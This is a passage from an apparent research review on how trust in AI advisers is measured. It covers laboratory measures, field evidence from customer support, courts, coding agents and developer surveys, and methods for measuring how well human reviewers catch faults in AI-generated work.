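In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with a task called matching, in which people see two options with one figure missing and fill in the figure that would make the options equally attractive. For example, a patient might read that a doctor is right 85% of the time and explains each diagnosis, and then say how accurate an AI that explains nothing would have to be to seem just as good.

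According to the prominence principle, the most important attribute has more weight in choice than in matching. If accuracy matters most to a patient, the patient might say that the AI has to be right 92% of the time to be as appealing as the doctor, but then choose an AI that is right 90% of the time over the doctor. Matching requires the patient to weigh accuracy against explanation carefully, whereas in a choice the patient can simply pick the more accurate option.

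Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended this to other measures. The most important attribute influenced choices and judgments of how strongly people preferred an option more than it influenced matching and monetary values. Ratings fell in between. If accuracy is what people value most in an adviser, their choices should favour the source they consider more accurate more strongly than their ratings do.

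The choices in Experiment 3 are consistent with this, because participants had more confidence in the algorithm and most of them bet on it. But Study 3b contradicts it. People who had seen the errors rated the model's estimates above their own, but most of them then bet on themselves.

These participants may have cared most about something other than accuracy, such as keeping control of their own bonus, which would reconcile their choices with the theory. But the theory can fit almost any result if researchers identify the most important attribute only after seeing what people chose. To test it on AI advice, they would have to ask people beforehand which attribute matters most. The theory also has a more general problem, since Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that their data on gambles were inconsistent with it.

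### Judging one adviser or two

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) kept the question the same and varied only whether people saw one option or two. Students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and said how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered more, though that difference on its own could be due to chance.

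Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one option rely on what they can judge without a comparison. Seeing a second dictionary lets them judge the number of entries too. Preferences should therefore reverse only if one option is better on something hard to judge alone and the other is better on something easy to judge.

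A later experiment in the same paper, with 202 students, removed the reversal. The options were two CD players, one with better sound and the other with room for more discs. The description gave sound quality as a distortion figure, such as 0.003%, which meant little to most students. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, but when each student saw only one, the player that held more discs drew higher offers. When Hsee added the range of distortion figures on the market to the description, students offered more for the better sound either way. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) later reviewed many studies that found reversals between joint and separate evaluation and explained them the same way.

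This also affects how to interpret the gambling experiments, because people chose between two bets but priced them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested these two differences separately and found that the preferred gamble depended on whether people evaluated the gambles together or one at a time, not on whether they chose or priced them. Research on AI often combines the same differences, since people betting on a forecaster evaluate the forecasters together, while people in an advice-taking task usually see only one adviser.

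Suppose an AI is right 88% of the time and gives no reasons, while a human is right 80% of the time and explains everything clearly. Someone who sees only one of them may not know whether 80% is good for this task, but can tell whether the explanation is clear. People should therefore favour the human in separate evaluation and the AI in joint evaluation, where they can compare the two accuracy rates. This is the opposite of the popular summary of the conflict, which is that people favour humans when they choose and algorithms when they take advice.

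The cases give this prediction mixed support. Castelo's participants saw one source at a time and mostly rated the human higher, as predicted. Logg's participants also saw one source at a time, but they gave the algorithm more weight. The pooled analysis by Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI when people dealt with only one source, the opposite of what this example would lead us to expect. However, its data cannot show whether one source was better on something hard to judge.

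In Experiment 2 by Logg and colleagues, joint evaluation did not reverse the preference for the algorithm. This is not evidence against Hsee's hypothesis, which gives reason to expect a reversal when one option is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate and the other is better on one that is easy to evaluate. The descriptions set up no such conflict, since they named only "an algorithm" and "another participant". Most people probably understood both terms. When the team asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics or calculation and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure.

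In Study 3b of the 2015 experiments, people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's were no more likely to bet on the model than people who saw only the model's (42% against 44%). Those who saw both should have chosen the model more often, because they could see that it did better. People's forecasts had almost twice the model's error. Those who saw only the model's forecasts had no such comparison, so they could not easily tell whether missing by several ranks was a poor result.

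In the work by Harvey and De Baets, guidance about accuracy could eliminate the effects of feedback. Similarly, knowing the range of distortion figures for the CD players made an otherwise meaningless figure useful. Runs of individual errors may still be hard to judge even side by side, but no experiment in the table tested this directly.

### What noisy measures can explain

The theories above concern systematic differences between measures. Measures can also disagree because they are noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. A standard formula links it to the correlation that researchers observe:

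observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A questionnaire with several questions about trust might have a reliability of 0.8. A single decision about one piece of advice might have only 0.3, because it also depends on the case, a lucky guess or a moment of inattention. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, the researcher should expect to observe

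0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.29

A study needs about 20 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 90 for one of 0.29. A smaller study could easily miss the weaker correlation and report that trust and reliance are unrelated.

Measurement error could explain part of the weak link that Antoniou found between people's general trust in algorithms and their verdicts on chatbots' answers. The trust question accounted for about 4% of the variation in verdicts, a correlation of about 0.2. But each person's verdict score came from only five verdicts, so it may be unreliable. If the reliability were 0.8 for the trust question and 0.3 for the verdict score, the true correlation would be about 0.4. The actual reliabilities could be higher or lower.

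Preferences between advisers are especially vulnerable to noise. To find out whether one person relies more on algorithms than on humans, a researcher has to subtract one WOA from another. If both weights vary equally between people and are equally reliable, then

reliability of the difference = (reliability of each weight − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If each weight has a reliability of 0.7 and the two have a correlation of 0.6, their difference has a reliability of only (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The weights are correlated because people who take advice from one source tend to take it from the other. Subtracting one weight from the other therefore removes much of what is stable about a person but leaves the measurement error.

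In studies like Himmelstein and Budescu's, random noise could hide a link between the sources individuals prefer and the advice they use. It is a poorer explanation for their finding that the source made no detectable difference across the whole group, because random noise makes a group average less precise but does not push it in either direction.

Measurement noise cannot reverse a result. Reliabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the square root of their product does too. Multiplying a positive correlation by that number can shrink it to zero but cannot make it negative. A small sample may still show a negative correlation by chance, but repeated studies should not consistently show one.

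The same limit applies to choices. If a share p of people truly prefer the AI, and everyone has the same probability e of picking the wrong option by mistake, then

observed share choosing the AI = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If 70% of people prefer the AI and 20% of choices are mistakes, 62% will choose the AI. If 40% of choices are mistakes, 54% will. The majority disappears only when people choose at random, and most people will choose the human only if more than half of choices are mistakes.

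Lichtenstein and Slovic used a model of this kind to test whether carelessness explained their reversals. The model assumed one true preference and allowed different error rates for choosing and pricing. They used the pattern of answers to calculate p × (1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25 for any share p. The result was above 0.25 in all three experiments, so random errors alone could not have produced the reversals. People in the first experiment also reported equally strong preferences whether they later reversed them or stayed consistent, which makes indifference an unlikely cause.

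Study 3b also needs a systematic explanation, because random errors in the ratings would not give the model a higher average, and random errors in the bets would not turn a majority for the model into one for the human. Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people with equal confidence in both forecasters tended to choose the human. That tendency is systematic and could have shifted the majority to the human.

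### One kind of trust or several

One position is that people have a single degree of trust in an AI and each method measures it badly. A rating also reflects how someone uses the scale, a bet on oneself also reflects attachment to one's own judgment, and weight of advice (WOA) also depends on how good the first estimate was. If so, the measures should agree once researchers remove these influences and ask enough questions.

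Some results support this view. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, a higher stated accuracy raised trust ratings, agreement and switching. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback lowered both their ratings and their reliance when the assistant was repeatedly wrong. Logg and colleagues conclude that algorithm appreciation was robust to "a variety of elicitation methods", and in their experiments WOA and participants' choices favoured the same source.

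The other position is that the measures capture different things, so their results need not agree. A rating can express an opinion about quality, while a choice also depends on how much the person values the alternative they give up. In Antoniou's model, people may avoid algorithms because they believe them less able, or because they dislike selecting them regardless of ability. If people only mark answers as correct or incorrect, their marks may reveal the belief but not the dislike. The graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed also had reasons other than trust for using AI.

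After the last gambling experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their points repeatedly. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings, and one of them described choosing and pricing as "two different models."

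Findings by Mellers and colleagues suggest a position in between. Under certain conditions, people's ratings and prices drew on the same underlying values, but ratings fitted a sum of probability and value, while prices fitted a product. Something similar could happen with trust in AI. Suppose someone scores an AI 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for how well they understand it, and a human 0.6 and 0.5. Adding the scores favours the AI (1.2 against 1.1), while multiplying them favours the human (0.30 against 0.27). The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, so a reversal does not prove that the person holds two kinds of trust.

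A low correlation between a questionnaire and people's decisions doesn't show that the two measure different things, since noise can also produce one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could measure the same people's trust in the same AI many times with each method. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single decision has a reliability of 0.3, which rises to about 0.81 for the average of ten similar decisions. If both measures reflect exactly the same trust, averaging ten decisions should raise the observed correlation from 0.49 to about 0.80. If the true correlation is 0.6, the observed correlation should rise only from 0.29 to about 0.48, and further repetition would add little.

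Even if ratings and behaviour were almost perfectly correlated, they could still differ on average. Everyone could rate the AI slightly lower than their behaviour implies, which could reverse the group's preference without changing anyone's rank. A supporter of the single-trust view would then have to say which measure is biased. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the evidence on joint and separate evaluation does not settle whether either one is reliable. The same is true of ratings and choices of AI advisers, unless researchers can check both against an independent standard, such as which source would have given the person better results.

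## Which measure predicts behaviour in deployment

Another independent standard is what people do once an AI becomes part of their work. To test the measures against this standard, researchers could ask several hundred employees to rate their trust in a new AI tool, bet on its answers or their own, and complete an advice-taking task. They would then record how much each employee used the tool over the following months and see which measure's scores best predicted that use. A weaker test would compare the average result of a study with the average behaviour of similar people doing similar work.

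None of the field studies described below ran the stronger test. Most recorded behaviour without first measuring trust, and the surveys collected answers about trust but no data on behaviour. The pooled analysis by Li and colleagues also showed that field evidence of any kind is scarce. The evidence is therefore not enough to rank the measures, but it can show which of them most resembles a given decision at work and how the two differ.

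People make several kinds of decision about an AI at work, and a different measure comes closest to each:

| Decision | Example | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an output | Sending a reply that an AI drafted | Many decisions on single cases, with right and wrong outputs counted separately |
| Revising a judgment | Changing a valuation after seeing an AI's | Weight on advice |
| Delegating a whole task | Letting an AI edit files without asking | A choice between the AI and oneself for that task |
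| Adopting a tool | Signing up for an AI financial adviser | A choice between the AI and the real alternative, before seeing any advice |

### Approving an output

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied after-sales support at Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company. Their experiment covered 5,940 people in their first year of answering customers' messages. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

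These workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, but usage varied widely, with 17.9% of them never using the assistant and 6.2% using it in every chat. The average rises to 28.7% if each person's working day counts equally, because usage tended to be higher where people handled fewer chats.

The logs do not record why people ignored a suggestion, so the 21.5% may not be a sign of algorithm aversion. Someone who read the AI's diagnosis and typed it in their own words counts as not having used it. Someone who sent the AI's text may have been about to write the same thing, and this last ambiguity also affects the agreement fraction.

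Ignoring the assistant was also sensible for some workers. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat instead of none raised customers' ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But among the 20% of workers with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. Workers who had higher ratings before the experiment also tended to use the assistant less. So even if a trust score had predicted how much workers used the assistant, it might not have predicted whether they used it well.

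Records from before a tool existed can partly replace the first answer that a laboratory study would ask for. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses such records from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether the county should investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It also flagged the calls with the highest risk that a child would have to leave home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss these.

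The researchers analysed 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool was introduced, and worked out which ones it should have flagged. Workers investigated 58% of these calls before they had the tool and 71% once they had it. The 71% alone could overstate their reliance on the tool, because they already investigated most such calls without it. The share they dismissed fell from 42% to 29%, so on balance the tool changed 31% of the decisions it could have changed (13 / 42). This figure is rough, because the calls before and after were different and the tool did not flag all the calls it should have.

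A technical glitch had fed wrong data into some of the scores, which let the researchers see how workers responded to errors. Workers investigated 66% of all the calls the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They could catch some of the errors because they heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which were correct. Laboratory participants often have no information beyond what the AI has, so a laboratory study could underestimate how many errors such workers catch.

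A worker who trusted the score would not always follow it. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, risk is only one factor in the decision, so a worker might believe a high score and still dismiss the call because the county had recently investigated the family.

Extra information does not always lead to better overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed judges' bail decisions. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

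The evidence from both the hotline and the courts supports measuring approval case by case, including some cases where the tool is wrong. A rating or a bet gives one score for the whole tool, which could not have shown that hotline workers would follow the tool less often when it was wrong, or that most judges would override it badly.

### Revising a judgment

*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* comes closest to checking laboratory results against the field. It combines two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews to study how financial technology experts evaluate investments with AI advice. The advice significantly changed their evaluations only when it recommended against investing.

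The experts' beliefs about AI explain the difference. They thought AI could apply explicit criteria well, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. They believed explicit criteria could be enough to reject an investment, but that approving one also required tacit knowledge. So when the AI recommended investing, they assessed the tacit criteria themselves and often disagreed with it. They did not treat human recommendations to invest and to reject differently in this way.

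An average weight on advice can predict behaviour poorly when people weigh some kinds of advice more heavily than others. Suppose experts give a weight of 0.5 to advice against investing and 0.1 to advice in favour. In a laboratory task with equal numbers of each, their average weight is 0.30. At a firm where the AI recommends against 90% of applications, it is 0.46, and at a firm where the AI recommends 90% of them, it is 0.14, although the experts treat each kind of advice the same way in all three settings. A laboratory weight will predict the weight at work only if the mix of advice is similar, or if the researcher reports a separate weight for each kind.

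Researchers can also measure advice taking in a real service. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice, some from an AI alone and some from an AI and a human together. They gave the advice to the bank's customers and measured how far the customers followed it. If the same customers had also done a laboratory advice-taking task, the researchers could have tested directly whether the weight people give advice in the laboratory predicts the weight they give it at the bank.

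### Delegating a whole task

Stated trust strongly predicts how much of a task people say they would delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent (a system that can act by itself) might do for them, such as booking travel or suggesting a diagnosis. Each person rated their trust in the agent for nine of the tasks and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from "none" to "the entire amount".

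Each extra point of trust on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation by 3.03 (95% confidence interval 2.52 to 3.65). For example, one more point of trust would raise a person's chance of wanting the AI to do at least "a lot" of a task from 50% to about 75%.

However, each person gave both answers in the same survey, about an imaginary situation and on similar scales. Someone who tends to pick high numbers would pick them for both questions, and someone who has just said they trust the AI may want to sound consistent. Wheeler and colleagues did not observe anyone delegating, so the odds ratio measures how strongly the two answers are associated, not how well trust predicts behaviour.

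The survey is more useful for choosing what to ask. Once the researchers controlled for how much people trusted the agent with the task, general attitude to AI did not reliably predict how much people would delegate. Comparing trust in humans with trust in AI could also mislead. On average, respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), but in 41% of cases they wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task. For many everyday tasks, the realistic alternative to using an AI is doing the work oneself, not hiring someone.

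Usage logs show what people actually delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

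Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A researcher who recorded only automatic approval would conclude that trust grows with experience, while one who recorded only interruptions could conclude that it shrinks. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

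Neither record measures trust alone. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The difference between new and experienced users may also be partly due to who stayed, since people who disliked the agent are less likely to have reached 750 sessions.

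People delegate parts of a task, which a simple choice between an AI and oneself also fails to capture. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In about a quarter of their written answers, the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted the AI both to carry out work by itself and to help them with it. These stated preferences resemble the behaviour in the Claude Code sessions, though the two come from different people and mostly different tasks.

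Laboratory findings about experts may also not carry over to delegation. In the same logs, an instruction from a user who seemed to be an expert in the task set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. The national security experts in the 2019 experiments, by contrast, took less advice than laypeople. An expert programmer can specify the work precisely and check the result, while those experts received only a number. But Anthropic used an AI model to judge expertise, partly from how precisely people worded their instructions, and precise instructions may lead to longer stretches of work regardless of who writes them.

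### Adopting a tool

People who would follow an AI's advice may still not choose to receive it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Musso (2023), a conference poster on financial decisions, also reports a slight preference for human advisers but no difference in how much people used the two kinds of advice.

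Either measure could therefore give a bank the wrong prediction. If customers have to sign up for an AI adviser, the rate at which people follow its advice would overestimate the service's popularity. If the bank adds AI recommendations to every customer's account, how often people choose an AI adviser would underestimate the recommendations' influence. These experiments did not test behaviour at a real bank, but they show why the measure should match how people will encounter the AI.

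The choice also has to include the real alternative, which for many tools is working without AI rather than asking a human expert. In the annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). Yet in the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output and only 33% trusted it (ADTmag, 2026). A prediction of adoption based on trust in accuracy would have been far too low. Like the graduate students who asked AI for help at night, developers can use a tool without relying on unchecked answers.

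The following year, trust seemed to soar. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. But the answer options had changed. Instead of rating their trust or distrust, respondents now said when they trusted AI. These are the answers of the 14,304 people who responded to the question:

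| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

A developer who checks everything an AI writes could have reported distrust in 2025 and trust in 2026 without changing their mind. In the 2026 survey, the share who trust AI is 87% if conditional trust counts, 23% if it includes only people who trust AI for many tasks, and 7% if they must also trust it with important decisions. The two surveys therefore cannot show whether trust rose, or by how much.

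The new question, about the conditions of trust, seems to fit reported use better than the old one. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Programmers can check familiar code fairly easily, but a mistake in a live system can affect customers at once. A single trust score does not capture this difference between tasks. However, the published figures do not show whether the people who gave cautious answers were the ones who kept AI away from live systems.

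The figures on use have weaknesses too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and may not represent all developers, and that the survey question changed in 2025 from whether people use AI to how often they use it. Someone who tries an AI tool once every few months might have answered no to the old question but would count as a user under the new one, so part of the rise from 62% to 79% could come from the wording. The survey also relies on developers' own reports, which are less direct evidence of use than a log.

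### What laboratory tasks leave out

Even a well-matched measure can fail to predict behaviour if the workplace adds pressures that the study lacked. Participants in most experiments answer one question at a time and have nothing else to do. At Alibaba, workers often had two or three chats open at once, and they used the assistant less when they had more chats open. Reading a suggestion takes time, even if it might save time later.

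A heavier workload can also increase reliance on AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people follow automated advice too readily. In Anthropic's data on other companies' AI agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The effect of workload probably depends on whether using the AI or checking it takes more effort. A laboratory study could test this by giving some participants several cases at once.

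Accountability can change reliance without changing what anyone believes about the AI. Laboratory participants who make a mistake lose a small bonus, while a judge who releases a dangerous defendant may face public anger. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. The judges had no new information about the defendant, but they could now point to a recommendation if the decision went wrong. Albright's results are consistent with judges being more lenient because the recommendations reduced their liability.

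Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their trust in the algorithm probably didn't rise and fall with the electoral calendar. A questionnaire might therefore have correctly measured the same level of trust in both periods and still missed a large change in reliance.

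*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, however, concludes that such tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's estimate concerns marginal cases, where a small influence is most likely to change the decision.

Defaults can also raise or lower reliance. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the setting, so relying on it fully takes an extra step. Some new users who approve every action may never have looked for the setting. In Allegheny County, workers who wanted to override a flagged call had to involve a supervisor, which discouraged overriding. Someone who trusted both systems equally could appear cautious with Claude Code and compliant with the county's system. In a typical advice-taking task, neither following nor ignoring the advice takes an extra step, since participants only have to enter a number.

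Most studies also end before habits can form. At Alibaba, average daily use of the assistant rose over the four weeks. People sent its suggestions unchanged in a steadily growing share of chats, while the share in which they edited a suggestion first stayed about the same. Ni and colleagues think people were becoming more familiar with the assistant. Reliance can also grow because the AI improves. Anthropic staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

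Feedback at work is often slower and less complete than in an experiment. A programmer can run the code and see within seconds whether it works. A hotline worker may never learn what happened to a child whose case the county did not investigate, and a judge cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Experiments that reveal the right answer after every decision, as the 2015 airline task did in its practice rounds, should therefore predict behaviour better in programming than in bail decisions.

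Frequent feedback can also mislead people. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, seeing interim investment results weakened people's preference for the AI's recommendations because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice. A good investment can lose money for a month, and an investor who checks an app every day will see many more such losses than a participant in a one-hour study. The investor may therefore abandon an adviser that the participant would have kept.

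## What follows for studies of human oversight

Under human oversight, a person checks an AI's work and can correct or stop it. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, warns that people may accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle, and that their involvement can make the results worse. A study of oversight therefore has to test whether people catch the AI's errors without rejecting too much good work. This requires both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects.

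### A reviewer with 1,000 changes

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes to a computer program and 20 of them are faulty. A reviewer rejects 10 sound changes and 6 faulty ones and approves the other 984, including 14 faulty ones. The reviewer's agreement with the AI is still 98.4%, close to the 98% of a perfect reviewer, who would approve only the 980 sound changes.

| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound changes rejected (of 980) | Agreement with the AI | Right decisions |
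|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 6 | 10 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| A perfect reviewer | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Someone who rejects 20 changes at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| Someone who approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98.0% |

Agreement cannot distinguish the perfect reviewer from the one who rejects changes at random. The share of right decisions can, but on that measure the reviewer who approves everything unread scores higher than the one who catches six faults, because missed faults and needless rejections count equally.

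A trust rating would not help either. The AI is right 98% of the time, so a reviewer could reasonably rate it 6 out of 7 whether they catch all 20 faults or none. The rating reflects the reviewer's attitude to the AI as a whole, but the detection rate depends on how they handle the 2% of its work that is faulty.

The average weight on advice (WOA) has the same problem. Suppose the AI estimates the value of 1,000 houses and gets 20 badly wrong. One valuer gives every estimate a weight of 0.90. Another gives the 980 sound estimates a weight of 0.918 and the 20 bad ones a weight of 0. Both have an average WOA of 0.90, but the first adopts 90% of every large error and the second adopts none.

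### Confidence and detection in two experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. One silent defect made a billing function ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

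Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first three tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the last three). A researcher who had asked only about confidence would probably have concluded that the oversight worked.

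Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. These ratings averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager could therefore use such ratings to identify which of a reviewer's reviews were weaker, but not to compare one reviewer with another.

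Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that researchers also track how much people verify an AI's output. In this experiment, a simple count of checks would have overstated how well participants did this. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they test a relevant requirement and produce evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant. Many of the other checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.

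An oversight study needs to measure both how often people catch defects and how often they reject sound work, but the researchers report no false rejection rate for this experiment. Participants who distrusted all of the agent's code and rewrote it could have fixed many defects while wasting time on sound work. The low stakes may also have lowered the detection rate, as one participant said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully.

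*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. The researchers showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, half of them wrong, and asked whether each assertion was correct. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, and it did not depend reliably on whether their judgment was right.

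These programmers had a detection rate of 49%, well above the 30% of the reviewer in the example, and a false rejection rate of 26%. But if the same rates applied to the 1,000 changes, the programmers would catch about 10 faults and reject about 256 sound changes. Only one in 27 of their rejections would be justified, compared with six in 16 for the reviewer.

Each participant judged some assertions with an explanatory comment and some without. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99), but they were right less often (54.3% against 62.7%). Accuracy with these incomplete comments was reliably lower than with complete comments, but not reliably lower than with no comment. Still, a company that chose between these displays by asking reviewers how confident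 they felt could easily choose the worse one.

Both experiments recorded people's confidence in their own judgment, not their trust in the AI.

### How many faults a study needs

To estimate a detection rate to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly this many faulty items:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected detection rate. For a rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01, or about 81. If 2% of changes are faulty, reviewers would have to see about 4,000 changes, which would take about 340 hours at five minutes each. With only the 20 faults in the example, the margin is 20 points, so the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from 10% to 50%. The margin for the false rejection rate is only 0.6 points, because the reviewer saw 980 sound changes.

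Researchers also have to find out which changes are faulty. If they re-examined only the 16 changes that the reviewer rejected, they would find six faults and miss the other 14.

The formula assumes that the faults are independent and that reviewers' results do not depend on which faults the researchers included. Dissanayake and colleagues used only six different silent defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. If the 71 cases were independent, the margin around the average of 39% would be about 11 points. But for conclusions about other defects of the same kind, the sample size is six, and the margin is about 24 points. Adding participants would barely reduce that margin, so researchers who want to generalise need to include more kinds of fault.

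### Planting extra faults

Researchers can reduce the reviewing time by planting faults, a practice called seeding. If 10% of the changes are faulty, reviewers need to review only 810 changes to encounter 81 faults, which takes about 68 hours at the same speed. The researchers also know where the planted faults are.

The drawback is that a higher fault rate can change how people review. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51% of those images. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

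The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. Of the rest, 20% always showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images too, but raised more false alarms. The share across all the images rose only from 20% to 30%. Reviewers of AI output also look for rare faults among many sound items, though the images in this experiment were not an AI's work.

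Seeding could therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they normally are. Suppose it makes the reviewer in the example suspicious enough to reject 5% of sound changes instead of 1%. Even if they are no better at telling sound changes from bad ones, a standard signal detection calculation predicts that their detection rate would rise from 30% to about 56%. If a study reported only the detection rate, the reviewer would appear more skilled than they are.

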